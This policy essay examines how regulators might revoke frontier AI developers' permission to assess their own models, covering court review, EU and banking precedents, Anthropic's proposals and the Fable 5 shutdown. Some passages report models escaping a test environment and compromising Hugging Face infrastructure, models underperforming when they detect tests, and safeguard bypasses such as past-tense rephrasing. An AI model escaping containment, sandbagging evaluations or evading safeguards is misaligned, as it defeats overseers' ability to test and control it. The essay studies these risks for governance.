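Independent review comes after the Secretary has issued a final order. The developer can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, but the order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The court can set the order aside if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The aviation statute gives judges no comparable test.

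The bill leaves a gap in judicial review before that point. Courts generally cannot review a provisional order until a final one follows, so a Secretary could stop a release for 45 days, let the order lapse and never defend it in court. The exception is for claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A complaint that the Secretary issued a particular order out of spite does not clearly qualify.

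An order under section 8 restricts a model but does not end reliance on its developer's self-assessments. The order covers the models it names, modified versions of them and, unless it provides otherwise, later models trained in substantial part on their outputs, weights or internal representations. The developer's assessment of any separate model counts as much as before. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, criticises it because the government would see many incidents but could act only on large ones. A developer whose tests prove worthless could avoid section 8 altogether if its models are not dangerous enough to trigger it.

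A legislature could adapt the procedure to revocation by requiring a written finding that a developer's assessments are no longer reliable, but it would have to change the 90-day limit. The limit protects the developer of a blocked model from an order that stays in force only because no one has lifted it. If a revocation expired after 90 days, the developer would regain its permission even if its assessments had not improved.

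### Political use

Discretion lets an official punish a company for reasons unrelated to its safety work. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 tested how closely courts will examine such reasons, though it concerned military purchasing rather than risk assessment. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. After the talks failed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two legal provisions.

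A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, concluding in the *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026) that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment and denied it the process that the Fifth Amendment requires. The judge noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing a contract with the company immediately after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. An internal memo also hurt the government's case. According to Taft's *Federal Court Enjoins Trump Administration’s Anthropic Ban for Government Contractors*, the court observed in an earlier ruling that the memo had tied the company's rising risk level to its dealings with the press.

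A divided panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in September, accepting the Pentagon's national security grounds, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. MeriTalk reported that the court, in earlier refusing to pause the designation, weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict.

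Written reasons and a right to see the evidence can expose a bad motive if the motive left traces and a court is willing to look. They offer less protection once the government invokes national security, as an AI regulator easily could. Section 8 adds a different safeguard. Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk only through that section. That would rule out using export controls for this purpose, as the government did against Fable 5 while citing other authority, but officials could still act if they gave a different reason.

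### Uncertainty for developers

Companies can plan for strict rules more easily than for unknown ones. De Mooy criticises a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine models for up to 30 days before release. The White House has said it will keep the framework secret. De Mooy accepts such reviews as reasonable, but wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, limit its length and let the release go ahead if the review isn't finished by the deadline. Export controls offer a precedent, since officials have long published technical thresholds for encryption while keeping their assessment methods classified.

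Under the same approach to revocation, a developer would know who decides, how long the decision can take and how to regain its permission, but not whether a particular mistake will lead to revocation. Firms in other fields learn this from past decisions. There are so few frontier developers that useful precedents could take decades to accumulate.

### Expertise

Procedural requirements increase the expertise a regulator needs without providing it. A regulator that must write a finding, defend it at a hearing within 30 days and produce a new one every 90 days needs staff who can argue with a developer's engineers about the company's own tests.

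*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* doubts that the bill would give the regulator the money and staff it needs. The bill creates the Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions, with no authorised budget or special hiring powers. An earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. The new office would also have to write its main regulations within 180 days while still recruiting.

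Drafting fixed triggers takes expertise too, but a legislature or agency can get much of it from outside. A regulator that relies on judgement needs expertise every time a developer contests a decision. Officials without it would tend to accept the developer's explanation unless something had gone obviously wrong, which would amount to following a crude list of triggers that nobody had published or debated.

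## Intermediate designs, and the view that no permission should exist

A legislature can make one step towards revocation compulsory and leave the others to the regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, a warning from scientists can start an official review of a model. EU banking law requires a bank to fix a defective risk model or lose permission to use it. Anthropic has proposed that a US agency act only on violations from a closed list but choose the remedy itself. Only the banking law concerns a permission that a regulator can revoke, so an AI law would have to adapt the other two.

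### Review after a scientific alert

The AI Act provides for a panel of independent scientists to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 90, the panel may send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

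The Office can then demand documents under Article 91 or evaluate the model under Article 92. It may evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to determine whether the provider is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. It can require access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

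Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so the Office could receive a well-argued warning and do nothing. It can also act without an alert. OpenAI itself told the Office about the July 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

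To make review compulsory, a legislature would have to change "may" to "must" and add a deadline. That small change could affect developers a good deal. In the earlier example, a developer skimped on $20 million of testing because it expected only a one-in-three chance of revocation if discovered. Suppose the regulator opens a review in half of all cases and revokes after two-thirds of its reviews. If the law compels a review every time, the chance of revocation after discovery rises to two in three, and the expected loss from skimping rises from about $17 million to about $33 million. Proper testing then costs less than skimping, even though the regulator keeps full discretion over the outcome of each review.

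The calculation assumes that the regulator stays as strict when it has to review every case. The regulator might become less strict, because the cases it used to ignore were probably weak or politically awkward.

A compulsory review can have a fairly vague trigger, because after a false alarm the developer has lost only staff time and had to make some disclosures, and it keeps its permission. The law can therefore let scientists use their judgement about when to call for a review. The drawback is that a developer whose tests are worthless also keeps its permission until the review ends.

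### Repair the model or lose the permission

Article 101 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive covers banks that calculate their capital needs with their own models. Supervisors must check at least every three years whether each bank still meets the conditions of its permission. They must pay particular attention to changes in the bank's business and to new products.

A bank that no longer meets the conditions for its permission must present a plan for complying again or, where the EU's capital rules allow it, show that its non-compliance has no material effect. If the bank presents a plan, the supervisor must set a deadline and demand a better plan if the first one looks unlikely to work. If the bank seems unable to comply within an appropriate time, the supervisor must revoke the permission or limit it to the areas where the bank complies or soon can.

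The supervisor still has to judge what is material, which plans are credible and how long a bank should have to carry them out. But once it has found that a bank falls short, it has to act. The bank also has the burden of showing that a defect is harmless, which makes sense for AI too, since the developer has most of the evidence.

Limiting the permission would also work for AI. A developer that tests well for cybersecurity risks but poorly for biological risks could lose its permission only for the biological ones. This would disrupt its releases less than full revocation, and the regulator would have less reason to ignore the problem.

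However, the chance to repair weakens the incentive to do the work properly at the start. Suppose a developer caught skimping only has to pay for the $20 million of testing it should have done earlier. If the chance of being caught is one in four, skimping has an expected cost of $5 million. Proper testing would be cheaper only if being caught cost the developer more than $80 million in total.

Article 101 partly deals with this problem. When supervisors find material deficiencies in how a bank's model captures risk, they must have them corrected or limit the consequences, for instance by requiring extra capital, which the bank can have to hold for as long as the defect lasts. An AI law could similarly require an outside test before every release until the developer finishes its repairs.

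Article 101 has a more specific trigger for models of trading losses. If losses exceed the model's forecasts on enough days to show that the model is not accurate enough, the supervisor must either revoke the permission or impose measures to make the bank improve the model promptly.

### A closed list of violations

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June as a proposal mainly for the US federal government. Developers would assess their own models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Within six months of the law's enactment, they would also have to start regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report. A government agency would read the results and look for any of four violations:

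1. The developer has not completed and published the required system cards (reports on individual models), risk reports or independent evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not disinterested or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the developer's models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

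The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. The ban is the closest to revocation, because the developer could no longer release its next model based only on its own risk assessment.

Anthropic offers several optional safeguards against overreach, which legislators could combine. Under "cabined discretion", the agency could act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of risk. Under court enforcement, it would have to sue for a remedy. In cases of imminent catastrophic risk, it might get a provisional remedy that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the framework, Anthropic accepts that legislators might begin with something lighter.

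A closed list of violations can still leave room for subjective judgment. Anyone can check whether a report is missing, but officials could argue for months about whether an evaluator had enough access. The fourth violation is easy to establish if a report plainly describes the risk as significant, but that depends on what the developer and the evaluator chose to write. A developer that candidly reports a significant risk from a model it has deployed gives the agency a violation to act on, while one that underestimates the same risk does not, unless the evaluator disagrees.

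The framework therefore relies heavily on good evaluators. Anthropic recognises that developers may shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. It also hopes that a government agency will eventually be able to do the evaluations itself. If that happened, cabined discretion would restrain the government much less, since one group of officials could make the finding that allowed another to act.

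### One event under four designs

Suppose a developer's assessment concluded that its model could not help a novice past a particular difficulty in growing a pathogen. On day 0, university researchers report that the model can do so if the user has better prompts and some laboratory software. The developer plans to release its next model on day 60, after testing it with the same methods. The event and dates are invented, and the table assumes that each law includes a permission to self-assess.

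| Design | Who decides what | Release on day 60 | When the permission could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full automaticity.** The permission ends if a government laboratory reproduces a capability that the developer had ruled out. | The laboratory confirms the result on day 12. Nobody decides what follows. | Needs an outside assessment. | Day 12 |
| **Compulsory review** | A scientific panel issues an alert on day 20. The regulator must evaluate the model, finishes on day 110, and chooses whether to revoke. | Goes ahead on the developer's own assessment. | Day 110 |
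| **Repair or lose** | On day 30 the regulator concludes that the developer no longer meets its conditions. The developer submits a plan. The regulator sets a deadline of day 100 and judges the result. | Goes ahead, with any extra tests the regulator has imposed. | Day 100, perhaps for biology only |
| **Closed list** | The agency finds no violation, because the developer published everything and a qualified evaluator with full access agreed with it. On day 130 the evaluator's next review finds a significant risk. The agency chooses a remedy or asks a court for one. | Goes ahead on the developer's own assessment. | Day 130, or later if a court decides |

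The automatic rule is by far the fastest, and the only one certain to stop the developer from relying on the same tests on day 60. It is also the most vulnerable to error. If someone discovers on day 40 that the laboratory software had supplied the missing step, the developer will have lost its permission for four weeks because of a mistake it did not make.

The closed list does worst here because the evidence came from people who are not on it. Even if the agency accepted everything in the researchers' paper, it would have no grounds to act. The list would do better if the evaluator had originally had only three days with the model, because the third violation would then apply immediately.

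A drafter could combine the designs by having the laboratory's confirmation suspend the permission for the next release only, while the regulator conducts a compulsory review. The developer could then face a delay to one model, and the regulator would not have to risk relying on the same tests again.

### How Anthropic's position moved

On October 16, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, described it as a translation of the June framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). But the bill was considerably weaker on enforcement than the framework.

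The draft bill made going to court the Commerce Department's only way to stop a model, whereas in June it had been one option. A single federal court in Washington could suspend a model for an initial 45 days, according to Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026). The threshold reported in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) was the level of harm that California's SB 53 uses to define catastrophic risk.

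Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that under the draft bill, Commerce would have to make its own detailed case for why a model was dangerous, separate from an independent evaluator's findings, and the court would defer to neither. Under the June framework, an evaluator's finding of significant risk was enough for Commerce to seek a remedy. That framework also suggested exploring licences for evaluators, whereas the draft lets them certify themselves. Bullock, quoted by Hashim, expects that auditors would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

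Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, said that a law overriding state safety rules should at least be able to evolve. Under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.

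Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but agreed that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody does. He promised to revise the language on state law. Mowshowitz was unconvinced, arguing that some AI mistakes cannot be undone, so the government has to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave an early outline of legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that went further than either document. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, government agencies or third parties they license would test frontier models, and the government could block an internal training run as well as a release. It would have to follow a defined administrative process, which Amodei wants as a guard against arbitrary and secretive decisions. An agency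 would also block models that reached certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Parekh considers the combination close to a licence to train. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

Anthropic has a large financial interest in the outcome. When it published the framework, it was preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* pointed out. The November essay came out less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. Critics disagree about whether that interest favors stricter or weaker rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted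 that people would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. Hashim attributes the weakness of the October draft to the company protecting itself from a capricious government. Officials moved against Fable 5 two days after Anthropic published the framework, which fits Hashim's explanation but does not prove it.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks the specific proposals matter less than who makes them, because nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls the November essay a step in the right direction but wants a pause in AI research and an international agreement.

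This is a reason to ask whom each clause protects, though it doesn't settle whether a closed list is a good idea. Limiting officials' discretion would protect Anthropic if an official were hostile, but it would also shield a careless competitor from a diligent official.

### Independent testing for everyone

The testing that Amodei now proposes is close to the view that developers should never have this permission at all. Supporters of that view think a developer's own assessment should never be enough, however good its record. They would require independent testing of every frontier developer from the start, and the results, not the developer's conclusions, would determine whether it may release a model. Anthropic's framework contains the premise that "Self-assessment is not enough", but its evaluators would still review developers' self-assessments.

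A developer has a known financial interest in a favourable result from its first assessment onwards, yet a revocable permission treats it as reliable until something shows otherwise. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. It proposes that an independent body provide accreditation and funding.

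Revocation also comes late, because most triggers require something to have gone wrong. If the first serious error contributes to a catastrophe, revoking permission for the next model won't undo the harm. Errors that do no harm may go unnoticed if nobody outside the company runs comparable tests. Universal testing would produce those comparisons routinely. It would also spare the regulator from singling out one company, the decision most likely to invite leniency or accusations of favouritism.

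When Amodei called for binding rules in June, he argued that AI models should have to pass rigorous testing, as cars, aircraft and drugs do. Aircraft certification is a weaker precedent for prohibiting self-assessment than it seems, because the FAA delegates much of the work, including to manufacturers. Drug regulation is a better precedent for refusing to accept a company's conclusion, though the company still runs most of the trials and the regulator examines the data.

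Mandatory testing does little if nothing follows from a bad result. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. But Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the Center could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the Center missed its deadline. Karpf makes a similar point about the independent monitors that Amodei compares to bank supervisors. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties.

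Universal testing also leaves room for misplaced trust. Testers would still depend on the developer for access, records and an account of how its staff use the model internally. If a private body did the testing, the regulator would rely on that body's judgement and would need to know when to stop relying on it, which is why the FRONTIER Act lists grounds for revoking a verifier's licence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. For example, a developer could answer every later criticism by pointing to a test it had passed.

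### Whether there are enough evaluators

The usual reply is that there are not enough people to do the testing. Anthropic gives the lack of a mature set of independent evaluators as its reason for combining self-assessment with outside review. Khan likewise finds that OpenAI's blueprint depends on certified assessors and evaluation methods that do not yet exist.

But Khan counts only roughly five frontier developers and suggests that, at this scale, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. As an invented example, if five developers each released four important models a year, and each model took ten specialists six weeks to test, the work would come to 1,200 person-weeks a year, or about 25 people working full time. Doubling both the number of specialists and the testing time would raise this to about 100 people. Such specialists are scarce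 and expensive, but an agency of 100 would still be small.

A shortage of good methods is harder to fix by hiring. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. If no one knows how to measure a model's tendency to escape control, an independent team cannot measure it either. This weakens the case for treating a pass as proof of safety, but it gives the developer's judgement an advantage only where the developer's staff know methods or details that outsiders lack.

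A lack of evaluators is also a problem for a revocable permission. A regulator that revokes one developer's permission needs fewer testers than one that tests every developer, but it needs them within weeks and cannot predict when. If every developer has been assessing itself until then, there may be no experienced outside team. The regulator would then have to halt the developer's releases or restore its permission, and a developer that foresaw this would have little reason to fear revocation.

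## Capabilities and safeguard failures found after release

Evidence found after release lets a regulator compare what the developer concluded with what the model does. A contradiction between them is not enough to justify revocation, because even a careful assessment can reach a wrong conclusion. The regulator also has to ask how likely a sound assessment would have been to miss the same capability or safeguard failure.

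Whether a finding after release should trigger revocation depends partly on what the developer claimed. A *capability finding* contradicts a claim that a model cannot do something, such as help a novice grow a pathogen. A *safeguard finding* contradicts a claim that safeguards stop users from getting a model to do something dangerous that it can do.

### Why tests rarely show that an ability is absent

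A single success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the prompts, tools and computing budget the testers gave it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academics report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim omitting these conditions is only a claim about a testing configuration.

Testers can miss an ability purely by chance. If a model succeeds at a task in one attempt out of ten, testers who make five independent attempts have a 59 percent chance of seeing only failures. After 100 straight failures, they can be fairly confident that the success rate is below 3 percent. But if the rate is 1 percent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

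Developers use indirect arguments to support claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes three common ones. A developer may show that a new model is generally weaker than one it has already judged safe. It may show that the model cannot overcome a particular bottleneck, such as laboratory skill, that experts think holds attackers back. Or it may have novices attempt a simulated version of the dangerous task, some with the model and some without, and compare their results.

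Each argument can fail even if the developer runs its tests perfectly. For example, the experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck, or the older model may have been less safe than everyone thought. A later finding might then reveal a mistake that most specialists shared, which would be weak evidence that this developer assesses risk worse than its competitors.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in real use. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are supposed to, and good scores do not reliably predict behaviour with real users. In one study the report cites, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, which made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories but barely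 changed their benchmark scores. Testers also cannot anticipate every way of using a model. For example, researchers have got past some models' safety training by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

Models can widen the gap between test results and behavior in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that some models in experiments have performed worse in tests than elsewhere. They also warn that failing to find risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly if the testers had little access or few resources. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) had already concluded that current tests could not rule out a given harmful capability.

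### How much the computing budget matters

Testers can control how much computation a model uses on a task, usually measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured how much this choice affects results. Most of them work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models.

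The study tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on tasks from five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model made five separate attempts at each task with feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct, and five without. In every attempt, it could keep revising its answer until it ran out of tokens or began repeating itself. The table compares results at the token budgets evaluators typically use with results at the study's much larger ones.

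| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
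| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3, on the benchmark's own scale |

The gains in software engineering are small partly because evaluators already use large budgets there. In medicine, extra computation hardly helped even though the typical budget is tiny. The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 tasks.

McFadyen and colleagues also analysed earlier cybersecurity tests, which matter more for catastrophic risk. All ten models that attempted a set of 71 hacking challenges were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, models solved about 8 percent of AISI's cybersecurity tasks only when using more than 10 million tokens.

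Newer models generally benefited more from large token budgets, because they could solve harder tasks and did so more consistently. A budget that was enough to reveal what last year's models could do may therefore be too small for this year's. A token budget written into a statute would soon be out of date.

These results probably understate what a skilled attacker could achieve, because McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used one simple set-up for every model. Telling a model whether its answer is correct is realistic for hacking, since an attacker can usually see whether an intrusion has worked.

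### When a negative result turns out to be wrong

One of AISI's tests shows how a larger token budget can overturn a negative result. "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A model's failure to finish the attack within 10 million tokens would therefore not have shown that it couldn't finish with a larger budget.

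This was a government test, and nobody had relied on its negative result to release a model. Developers have sometimes avoided claiming that a dangerous capability is absent. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Evidence that one of those models can help a novice would contradict its developer's assessment only if it also showed that the safeguards did not work. As developers become unable to rule out dangerous capabilities in more models, regulators should expect more of the important findings to concern safeguards.

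### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The same underlying model powers Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted partners because it can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 had extra safeguards, including *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. A weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. In its launch announcement, Anthropic called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release". IntelliNews' *Anthropic releases public version of its most powerful AI model* reported that an external bug bounty programme had found no universal bypass (a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour) in more than 1,000 hours of testing.

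Anthropic claimed that its safeguards would block the model's dangerous capabilities. The headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) instead gave the impression that the model lacked them.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around one of the cybersecurity safeguards and notified Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

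On June 12, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Shortly after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get government approval before giving access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

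The government blamed Anthropic's response as much as the flaw. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*). A senior official complained of the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Another official said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to a Politico report relayed by We Got This Covered.

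People close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything and said the government gave no details in its first call. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities it revealed minor and already known. The company argued that recalling models over flaws like this would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

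Anthropic later published tests to support its position. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it.

Several outside experts sided with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response was disproportionate to the findings. She thought the model had given the sort of help defenders need. Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the order's legal basis was very weak, because Congress had not designed export controls for AI models that the public uses online. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order could discourage developers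 from being open with the government. After the controls ended, Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", as CyberScoop reported.

The government had some reason for caution. Anthropic itself had described the underlying capabilities as too dangerous for general release. Its assurance that the bypass was narrow was also hard to prove, because even if weaker models can reproduce everything in a report, the same method might still get something worse from the stronger model. Officials had to decide in hours, before Anthropic published its comparisons.

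The bypass may have been only part of the reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had lost some of the agencies' trust by giving more organisations access to an earlier Mythos model.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. In return for the government lifting the controls, the company agreed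 to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

The government acted against two models because of a safeguard finding, but it did not revoke any permission to self-assess, and Anthropic's other models stayed on the market. Anthropic afterwards promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, so that officials could run their own tests before release instead of relying only on the company's assessments. The promise was voluntary, and lifting the controls did not require anyone to decide whether the original assessment had been sound.

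If a law had made revocation depend on whether a finding contradicted the developer's assessment, the outcome would have depended on exactly what Anthropic had claimed. The company had said at launch that nobody had found a universal bypass and that it was probably impossible to make a model immune to bypasses. A narrow bypass contradicts neither statement. The claim "robust enough for a general release" is too vague for a single finding to refute. Fox Business, however, described the bypass as giving access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. If that was right, the finding undermined the central conclusion of Anthropic's assessment.

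### A scale for the severity of bypasses

Anthropic drew the lesson that developers and governments need a common way to judge how serious a bypass is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (a jailbreak is a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the model for it was the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. The draft has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. It combines scores on four criteria:

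- **Capability gain:** how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

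If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass is at level 0. Otherwise the four scores together give a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, for instance because no quick fix exists, but they cannot lower it.

A regulator could write into law that a bypass at level 3 or above triggers a review or revocation. That would be more objective than asking whether a bypass is "serious", but people would still have to judge each criterion. The hardest to judge is capability gain, which was the main point in dispute over Fable 5. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was fair, Amazon's bypass gave attackers nothing new and belongs at level 0. Someone who suspected that the technique could reveal more would score it higher.

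The comparison with available tools also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A safeguard bypass that let someone use a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been severe. The same result would score zero today, since every security scanner can detect Log4Shell. Today's tools are the right comparison when deciding how urgently to fix a bypass, but a regulator judging an old assessment should use the tools that were available when the developer made it. Otherwise a bad assessment would look better as competitors caught up with the developer's model.

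The discoverability score is also an unreliable measure of how well the developer tested. A technique gets the top score if it is already public or very easy to find. If it was easy to find, that is strong evidence of poor testing, because the developer's testers should have found it. But a technique that took a specialist six months to discover gets the same score once it is published, even though the developer may have tested well. A regulator interested in the quality of the assessment would need to score how hard the technique was to find before it became public.

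The scale covers only cybersecurity, and Anthropic calls it an early draft. A regulator could measure how objective it is by giving the same reports to several independent teams and comparing their scores. The regulator would also have to choose who assigns the official score, since a developer would benefit from a low one.

### How much one finding reveals

The value of a finding as evidence depends on how much more often such findings follow unsound assessments than sound ones. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 assessments, of which 20 percent are unsound. Outsiders later publish contrary findings about half of the unsound assessments and 10 percent of the sound ones. The table also shows a narrower trigger, which counts only severe findings that outsiders obtained with no more testing effort than the assessment claimed to cover. In this example, such findings follow 40 percent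 of unsound assessments and 2 percent of sound ones.

| | Any contrary finding | Only severe findings within the stated testing budget |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound assessments with a finding | 100 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Sound assessments with a finding | 80 of 800 | 16 of 800 |
| Chance that an assessment with a finding is unsound | 100 ÷ 180 = 56% | 80 ÷ 96 = 83% |

A regulator that revoked permission after every finding under the broad trigger would be wrong almost half the time. Under the narrower trigger, it would miss 20 more unsound assessments but avoid revoking permission over 64 sound ones. About one in six revocations would still be wrong. How many mistakes a regulator should accept depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

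When a finding follows an assessment, the chance that the assessment was unsound is *ua* ÷ (*ua* + (1 − *u*)*b*), where *u* is the share of all assessments that are unsound, *a* is the chance that an unsound assessment is followed by a finding, and *b* is the chance that a sound one is.

A trigger for safeguard failures needs a severity threshold, because almost every model's safeguards have some minor weakness that outsiders will eventually find. If any bypass counted, *a* and *b* in this formula would both be close to 100 percent, and a finding would leave the chance of unsoundness at about 20 percent, where it started.

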